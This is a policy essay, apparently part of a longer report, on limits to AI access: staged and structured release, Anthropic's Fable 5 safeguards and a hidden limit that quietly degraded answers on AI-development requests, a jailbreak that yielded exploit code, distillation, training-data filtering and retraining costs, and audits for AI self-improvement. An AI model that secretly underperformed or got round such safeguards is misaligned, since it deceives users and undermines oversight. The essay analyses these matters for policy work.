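The best objection to resilience is that rapid progress may not leave enough time to build it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that if trends continue, AI capable of all remote work could arrive within a year, though it might not. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The estimate depends on unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. It also concerns the cause of the acceleration, so it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

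Suppose a country can replace a fifth of its hospitals' vulnerable computer systems each year, and that criminals will eventually get AI that can break into any it hasn't replaced. If they get it in one year, 80% of the systems will still be exposed, compared with 40% if they get it in three. The extra two years help only if the country keeps replacing systems. Doubling the rate of replacement would leave 60% exposed after one year. Resilience and delay therefore work better together than either does alone.

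Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They think evaluating models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare. But they expect restrictions on dangerous capabilities to gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the leading models. In the hospital example, three extra months would protect only another 5% of hospitals.

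## Limits on access to models, weights and training code

If restrictions on AI gain only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, that delay may help a lot with some harms and not at all with others. Limits on cybersecurity and biology features give defenders time to prepare for misuse. Limits on training code, or on help with AI development, can slow rival developers. Neither kind of limit stops employers from replacing staff with a commercially available model. Limits also give some people fuller access than others, which caused a public dispute when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

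### From internal use to full release

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, publish everything about it, or choose something in between.

| What outsiders get | What they can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights | Everything |
| An interface for vetted users | Use abilities that the public can't | Who uses the model, and for what |
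| An interface for the public | Use whatever abilities the developer leaves on | Who uses the model, and for what |
| The weights | Run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards | Nothing, once people have copies |
| The training code | Train a similar model, if they have enough chips and data | Its own model, if it keeps the weights |
| A description of the method | Write their own training code, if they also have skilled engineers | Its own model, code and data |

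When people use a model through an interface, it runs on the developer's computers and they receive only its answers, so the developer can check requests, ban people and change the model quickly. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently ends this control. But open weights also have benefits. A hospital could run such a model without sending patient data to anyone, and no company could alter or discontinue the hospital's copy.

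Withholding a model's weights does more to prevent misuse, while withholding its training code and methods does more to slow competitors. A criminal who has the weights can run the model on rented chips the same day. With only the training code, he would first have to pay for a training run, which for a frontier model is far more than most criminals can afford. A rival company that already has the chips may gain more from the code, because it can use the same methods in its next model.

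OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it published only a small version, because it feared people would use the largest one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It also withheld the training code and data. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the largest version, working from OpenAI's description. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage however it was released, so the episode is poor evidence about whether staged release prevents harm.

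In 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 only through an interface. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane later named this approach structured access, in which people can use a model while its developer controls how. One clear advantage over publishing weights in stages is that a developer can restrict the interface further after a mistake, whereas it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

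### Matching limits to harms

The next table compares the main limits by their likely effect on each harm.

| Limit | Misuse | Automated AI research | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking cyber and biology requests | Reduces it | Little effect | Little effect |
| Withholding the weights | Reduces it, because monitoring and bans remain possible | Slows rivals that would build on the model | Little effect if the model is on sale |
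| Withholding training code and methods | Little direct effect | Slows rivals but not the developer | Little effect |
| Blocking help with AI development | Little direct effect | Slows customers but not the developer | Little effect |
| Keeping the whole model internal | Reduces it | May speed up the developer's research out of public view | Delays it outside the company |

Keeping a model internal is the only access limit that does much to protect jobs, and a company that needs revenue can't do that for long. An insurance firm can automate its claims department without the weights, the training code or advice on hacking. All it needs is a model that reads claims well, which is what the developer wants to sell.

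Withholding weights might slightly slow the displacement of workers by keeping AI prices up. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs about half as much to run as leading US models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But employers who can't use a cheap open model pay the owner of a closed one instead, so withholding weights would protect a few jobs while concentrating more income among those owners.

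### Fable's visible limits

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that defend important software. Both run on the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so they differ in their safeguards.

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check its conversations. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason instead, unless they choose automatic switching.

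Anthropic reported at launch that these switches happened in less than 5% of sessions. It had made the limits broad so that it could release the model sooner, and it admitted that they would catch harmless requests. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 whatever their purpose, so people with legitimate purposes, such as cancer researchers, also lost some help.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer sure this was enough. In one of its tests, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three general biologists produced better plans than all three specialists in plant disease. The test had only six teams, and none worked without AI, but the result suggests the model can make up for some missing expertise.

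The cyber limits held up well in testing. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and found none, though AISI made some progress towards one. Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' Fable and Mythos data for 30 days to help it spot attacks spread over many requests. Enforcing access limits this way reduces privacy, even for customers who never ask about hacking.

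### The hidden limit on AI development

Fable had another limit, which Anthropic had not made visible to users. Fable would still answer requests to help build frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that feed data into a training run, but its answers would be worse. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which listed several methods Anthropic could use: changing the user's request before the model saw it, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, or applying a small piece of extra training.

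Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If nearly all the affected traffic came from those organisations, and they used Fable as much as the average customer, the limit would have affected at least 30% of their requests. They probably used it more than average, which would lower that share, but the limit still affected them significantly.

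Anthropic gave two reasons for limiting this kind of work. It was concerned about speeding up other developers that might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also said that relying only on its terms of service, which already banned using Claude to build competing models, would favour the developers most willing to break them. Anthropic concluded in the same system card that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its own researchers, so the limit was a precaution against the model helping researchers rather than replacing them.

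These reasons explain the limit better than they explain the secrecy. Hiding the block makes it harder for determined users to learn which requests to reword, but it also misleads honest users. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or Fable deliberately wrote poor code, and she may publish the wrong conclusion.

Nathan Lambert, who most recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, objected to both the limit on AI research requests and its secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the visible cyber and biology limits as consistent, though frustrating. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier to switch AI research requests to a weaker model. He also thought the limit on these requests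 looked designed to protect Anthropic's lead.

Other critics were harsher. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restrictions would hold back AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. His warning applies more to the open limits on biology than to the hidden one, which Anthropic had aimed at the training of large models.

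By June 10, Anthropic had apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limit visible. Two days after the launch, it rewrote the system card. Anthropic now openly switches requests for help with frontier AI development to an Opus model, much as Lambert had suggested.

The change addressed the secrecy but not the charge that Anthropic was holding back its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, considers it legitimate for the company to stop others from using its best model to develop frontier models, whether its motive is caution, self-interest or both. A heading in Anthropic's system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". This doesn't prove a selfish motive, because outsiders couldn't tell a safety measure against rivals from a commercial one. For the same reason, the company shouldn't be the only judge of how far such limits go.

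### The export order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

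The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the technique gave attackers no advantage over using models already available to them.

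Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process. But it argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially stop, because no developer knows how to make perfect safeguards.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* makes the best case for the government. Anthropic had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous for the public, so if people could easily bypass the safeguards, officials had reason to step in. The dispute therefore depends on how much the bypass unlocked. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though the company supplied most of it. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

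Nationality was a poor way to sort dangerous users from safe ones. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a Canadian hospital, but in practice it cut off both. It also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing, although they could still use Anthropic's other models. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on June 26.

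The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily people can find the technique. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on added ability, and an agreed scale might have made that clear before Fable was switched off for 18 days.

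### Should the leader hold itself back?

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, proposed a different response to Anthropic's worry about accelerating research. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, he suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no laboratory could pull dangerously far ahead. Anthropic had instead used its best model for its own research and limited what others could do with it.

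Howard doesn't want to slow self-improving AI and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. He argues that, to be consistent, a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should start with itself.

He is wrong that the frontier would stop. The leader could continue research with its older models and human researchers, and a rival could use the best model to build a better one. To see what the rule would do instead, suppose that the best model makes AI research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the next-best model makes it 1.3 times as fast. The leader starts six months ahead, where a month of progress is what either company would achieve in a month without AI.

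| Who may use the best model for AI research | Leader's progress in a year | Rival's progress in a year | Leader's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 18 months | 15.6 months | 8.4 months |
| Only the rival (Howard's rule) | 15.6 months | 18 months | 3.6 months |
| Both | 18 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Neither | 15.6 months | 15.6 months | 6 months |

In this example, Howard's rule slows the frontier by about 13% and shrinks the lead. The rival would catch up after two and a half years, and the two companies might then alternate in the lead. Stopping both companies would slow the frontier just as much without speeding up the rival.

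Incentives could make the slowdown larger. Companies want the best model partly because it helps them build the next one, so a company that had to hand this advantage to its competitors might invest less. It could also keep its best model secret. An unreleased model has no public ranking, so the rule might encourage the hidden internal use that worries people who put automated AI research first.

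The choice between Howard's rule and Anthropic's depends on which company seems more dangerous. Someone who fears a leader that nobody can catch should prefer Howard's, while someone more worried about a careless rival should be reluctant to give that rival the best research tool available. Limiting everyone would address both fears, but it requires an agreement that outsiders can check.

Howard's criticism is still a useful test of Anthropic's reasoning. The company's limit makes sense as a safety measure only if its own research is safer than its customers'. That may be true of some customers, but Anthropic is asking them to accept it on trust.

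### How long a limit lasts

Any limit on a closed model loses much of its value once people can download an equally capable one. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the last date when the best closed models were no better than today's best open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates, and AISI has made its own for cyber ability.

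| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, on models released by June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber gap AISI measured had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly, so these figures show no steady trend. The higher October figure doesn't mean the cyber gap widened over the summer, because the two cyber estimates use different tests.

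Even within AISI's tests, how far GLM-5.2 lags behind Claude models depends on the task. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On long simulated attacks, it reached only the level of Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a criminal would want a model to do.

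Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. A four-month lag on public tests would then be closer to eight months. The paper cautions that its data are imperfect, and that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

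A lag measured by looking backwards can also underestimate how long open-weight models will take to catch up. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponded to 8 points on its capabilities index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by 8 points. An open-weight developer that improved at that pace would need eight months, not four, to reach the level of today's closed models. The eight-month estimate matters more to defenders planning how quickly to replace old systems, though they can't count on it.

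Some attacks no longer require a closed model. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Limits on Mythos would not prevent these attacks, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could leave less time for them by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

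Theft could make an access limit ineffective much sooner than open competition would. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Limits on an interface therefore protect mainly against people who can't break into Anthropic.

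### Copying by distillation

Developers can use distillation to get around limits on access to a model's weights. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This mainly transfers the abilities shown in the answers, but it can save the developer a lot of the work of discovering how to produce those abilities.

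Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts in authoritarian countries to copy Claude this way. Lambert finds its claims too vague to be fully believable and has little sympathy for a company that complains about customers using a service they paid for. He guesses that the real problem is people tricking models into revealing the reasoning they write before answering, which is especially useful for training. If so, fully preventing this might make the models less capable, and companies would have to choose between protecting their methods and selling the best product.

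There is also little evidence about particular models. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, which left less than two months to collect GPT-5.5's answers and train on them. That would be quick but possible, because a developer could add such material late in training.

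Distillation may copy some abilities much better than others. Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July for open-weight release, performed far below the newest frontier models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, raises distillation as a possible explanation. A closed model may refuse to write advanced attacks, so the answers a copier collects could contain few of them. If so, blocking cyber requests would weaken open-weight copies as well as the original, and these limits would be more useful than the lag in general ability suggests.

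Fable's response to suspected distillation reduces what a copier can gain, but the copier still gets answers from Opus 4.8. One useful test is whether open-weight models fall further behind closed ones as more developers adopt similar limits. If the lag stays at a few months, open-weight developers are probably relying more on their own research or have found ways past the limits.

### Who keeps full access

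Lambert and Howard both argue that access limits concentrate power. Lambert doubts that one private company will keep control of a technology this powerful for long. He expects governments to want AI either under their own control or open to all, and considers an open ecosystem much safer.

The handling of Mythos 5 gives the charge some support. Anthropic decides, in consultation with the US government, who may use the model's strongest cyber abilities, and some US organisations regained access before Project Glasswing's foreign partners. The Center for AI Safety also cites a *Financial Times* report that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, uses Mythos for cyberattacks. Restricting access to keep the model from criminals has therefore not prevented its use in attacks, and has left one government with a tool that most of its potential targets can't use for defence.

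Open-weight models can help unvetted defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same report, Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The objection is serious, especially for hospitals with old equipment, but it doesn't help a small organisation excluded from a vetted programme.

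The charge that access limits protect the leading developer is strongest against limits on AI development, because they restrict outsiders in the activity that could extend the developer's lead but don't restrict its own staff. The charge is weakest against limits on designing viruses, where exclusive access gives Anthropic little commercial advantage and a mistake could kill a great many people. Limits on cyber capabilities fall in between, because the same ability can be used to defend networks or break into them.

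Developers could make access less concentrated without publishing everything. They could let an outside body decide who qualifies for a vetted programme, admit defenders from more countries, and apply limits on AI development to their own staff unless an outside evaluator approves the work. They could also set dates for reviewing each limit, since blocking something that any open-weight model can do protects nobody. Publishing the weights would spread access much further, but nobody could undo it if it proved dangerous. Even with public weights, the companies with the most chips could run far more copies of the model than anyone else.

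How people rank the harms should affect which limits on access they accept. Someone who puts misuse first can reasonably accept some concentration of economic power in exchange for six months to prepare, but anyone more concerned about that concentration should demand a much better reason, particularly for limits that hold back a developer's competitors.

### Limits now in force

Anthropic kept the two-level arrangement for its next release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes a general version with extra limits on biology and cybersecurity, and a second version with different safeguards. OpenAI likewise gives only selected testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. Both companies keep the weights of these models private.

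The US export order no longer applies, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. An executive order from early June asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic has promised government testers earlier access when a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security.

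Open-weight models face fewer checks. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed models but not open ones as of August, according to The Next Web. The Decoder reports that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its planned open release, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits or helping with attacks.

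## Limits on training data and on AI systems changing their own code

Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. This could reduce misuse even when a developer publishes the model's weights and can't monitor the people who use them. A separate proposal for automated AI research would require human approval before an AI system changes the code or data used to produce its successors.

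Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a small model from learning a narrow subject, though anyone with the right data can easily reverse this. The approval rule is much less developed, partly because people don't agree on what counts as an AI system improving itself.

### Removing knowledge before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build models that know little about the biology relevant to weapons. They worked in four steps:

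1. **Classify the documents.** An existing AI model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on risky biology. The researchers then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which was about 8% of them.
2. **Remove them.** The strictest version deleted everything flagged. A milder one used a second classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.
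3. **Train.** The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.
4. **Test what was lost.** They compared the models on risky biology and on unrelated subjects.

Classifying the training data used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. Testing was difficult because a model could score 46% on the standard biology test by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers dropped questions that other models could guess without reading them, and added a test in which the model rated each answer separately. On this added test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not visibly decline.

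These results show that filtering can remove a body of facts, but not that it would stop a frontier model from helping an attacker, since the models were weak and the test used harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. When given a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well, so an agent that can search the web could find what was left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could do the same search, so the model would add little. That is a good reply for a single fact, but a weaker one if the model can interpret fifty technical papers that the person couldn't follow.

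### How hard the knowledge is to put back

Anyone who has the weights can also train the model on the filtered-out material. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. Models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the alternatives tested.

That is still only about 0.06% of the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such retraining run would cost about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text could be the main obstacle. The datasets and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. In *Removing Information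 Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute even the measured resistance and argue that removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

Rathi and Radford (2026) later made filtering more precise in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This matters because models learn even from short fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English pages. Using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, they trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily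 than an unfiltered one, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a danger to avoid it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by also using some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The model, which had about a billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as many tokens, but only about 0.01% of the number it had originally trained on. After longer retraining attacks, it was no worse at medical questions than a model with token-level filtering.

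The results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences much as language models predict text. The models got worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. The largest model had three billion weights, and restoring its lost performance took 12 to 20 hours on one leading chip and cost $47 to $79. Removing the data mostly damaged predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and barely changed predictions of how mutations affect influenza's family.

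Some developers already filter this way. The biology models Evo 2 and ESM3-open were trained without large sets of viral data. Developers of general-purpose models may do less. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but deferred filters for individual harms until future models.

### Tiers for biological data

If anyone with the right data can retrain a model cheaply, restricting access to that data could do more to prevent misuse than filtering it out of one model's training set. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out the scheme, which has five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter technical controls at higher levels, and includes rules for newly created data.

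According to Lawfare's interview with Bloomfield, the levels run from 0 to 4 and depend on the abilities that data would give a model rather than on which pathogen the data describe. Measurements of how each mutation changes a virus's ability to spread might therefore get a higher level than another copy of its genome. Most data would stay open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe what the researchers endorsed as an "entreaty" against misuse, so the number may overstate support for these particular levels.

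The data tiers can do little about data that people have already downloaded, so the rules for new data matter most. Those rules would be hardest to apply during an outbreak, when vaccine researchers would need data on the new virus within days and the same data could be most useful to someone who wanted to make the outbreak worse. Any process for granting exceptions would have to work faster than an ordinary committee does.

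Other proposals apply tiers in different places. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes vetting the users of finished tools, which helps if a tool is already dangerous but not if its weights are public. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposes one tiered system for US federal biological data, to replace separate agreements at each agency. This is partly meant to make the data easier for legitimate researchers to combine, so tiers could help science as well as slow it down.

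### Why filtering suits biology better than code

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge found in few documents than on general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* draws a similar distinction and gives programming as an example of a valuable skill that is also useful for attacks.

Programming knowledge is precise but widespread. A program that sends a website thousands of requests can be used to test whether the site copes with heavy traffic or to knock it offline. Code that trains a model to spot tumours uses many of the same methods as code that trains a frontier model. No classifier could separate harmless code of this kind from harmful code, because the harm depends on how people use it.

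A developer could remove only detailed accounts of real attacks from the training data. That might help protect unusual targets, such as industrial equipment, but a model that understands software well can find flaws nobody has written about, as Astra did. Removing these accounts would also hurt defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defence needs agents with attack skills, and suggests restricting those skills to authorised users.

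Two searches of the research literature found no test of withholding code or AI research papers from a language model's training data, though a company may have run one privately. The main drawback would be a less useful model rather than a need for more computing power. A developer that removed code would lose one of its most valuable products and a tool its own engineers rely on.

Removing AI research papers would have much smaller drawbacks, since they are a small and recognisable part of the web. It would probably also achieve less, because an agent could read the papers online and much of AI research is ordinary programming. The filter would also make the model worse at safety research. A company could still train an unfiltered model for its own staff, so the limit might hold back customers and academics more than the laboratories closest to automating their research. Bodkin and colleagues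 mention a more direct proposal, a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

### Human approval for self-improvement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from China and Western countries. Their 2024 Beijing statement includes a red line for automated AI research, under which no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...".

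The wording is stricter than a simple approval rule because it also requires assistance. If an engineer approves an overnight run and goes home, the agent has approval but perhaps no assistance. The word "itself" is also unclear, because Claude can write code that trains a later Claude without changing its own weights. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about whether red lines like this can work.

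Chen and colleagues point out that people use "self-improvement" for very different activities, from a model revising its own answer to a system conducting AI research.

| What the AI system does | Does it change a later model? | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Revises its draft answer | No | Read the result |
| Scores web pages for use in training | Yes | Approve the method, but not each page |
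| Writes faster training code | Yes | Approve the code, perhaps without fully understanding it |
| Designs, trains and releases its successor | Yes | Nothing |

Most people would allow the revised answer, and the Beijing statement clearly forbids the unsupervised successor. The scoring and the code are harder to judge, and both are already routine. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model's ratings helped cut 1.3 trillion tokens of web text to 280 billion for a training set called FineWeb-Edu. Filtering data to guard against misuse can also involve an AI model. O'Brien and colleagues had one list the terms used to decide which documents to remove. A rule against AI systems altering training data would therefore need an exception for this filtering, which is one of the main safety measures against misuse.

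Yang and colleagues define self-improvement more narrowly, as a repeated process that builds on its own results without continuous human involvement. Under that definition, research that Claude "leads" while a person supervises wouldn't count. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says weaker loops, which still involve people, are arguably already operating.

A law based on the narrow definition would miss most of what laboratories do now, but a broad definition would cover much of their daily work, because AI already writes most new code at some of them. Under the broad definition, engineers would have to approve so many changes that they might do so without really checking them.

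### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means little if the person approving a change doesn't understand it. In October 2026 they proposed a comprehension audit, which tests the understanding of the people responsible for a piece of AI research rather than examining the code or the model.

Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a new training recipe, a dataset or a finished experiment, and study it before telling the team. They would then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody had time to cram. The team would explain the work for up to about 90 minutes without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

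At least one person would need a thorough understanding of each important part of the design, the code and the process. Good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results would be enough. Nobody would have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, since even experts often can't.

The team could pass, pass on the condition that it fixes gaps by a deadline, or fail. If it failed, it would have to stop developing the contribution, and the company would have to pause any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team showed that it had fixed the problem. An appeal wouldn't lift the pause. After repeated failures, a whole unit could lose its permission to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals wouldn't face discipline, because people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

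Auditors could find a widespread problem without checking everything. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits, so auditors would need other clues about where to look.

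Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in public AI projects to see whether people are paying less attention when they review code. By mid-2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% of that level on changes without it. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been spreading the same effort over more lines. Code review in public projects may also differ from code review inside frontier companies.

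Nobody has tried the audits yet. A three-month pilot would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, excluding setup. That seems a small amount of time for a company whose agents produce more code than its engineers can read. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested.

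The audits would test whether a team understands its changes, so a team that understood how its new method speeds up dangerous research could still pass. Strict audits could still slow research indirectly. If a team's agents produce thirty major changes a month and the team can properly follow only ten, it would have to hold some back or risk failing. A competitor without audits could use all thirty, so companies would have a reason to weaken the standard unless governments applied it to everyone.

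### The harm each limit could reduce

| Limit | Harm it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out narrow biological knowledge | Biological misuse | Retraining is cheap for anyone with the data |
| Tiers for biological data | Biological misuse | They can't recall data that is already public |
| Filtering out code | Cyberattacks and automated AI research | It removes a skill that customers and defenders need |
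| Filtering out AI research papers | Automated AI research, slightly | Agents can read the papers online |
| Human approval for self-improvement | Automated AI research | Nobody agrees on what it covers |
| Comprehension audits | Unnoticed errors or sabotage in automated AI research | A team can understand a dangerous change and still pass |

For biological misuse, filtering and data tiers make more sense together, because the tiers could keep attackers from getting the material they need to undo the filtering. Neither would do much about propaganda, which takes ordinary writing skill.

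None of these limits directly addresses job losses, though approval rules and audits might delay some by slowing the arrival of more capable models.
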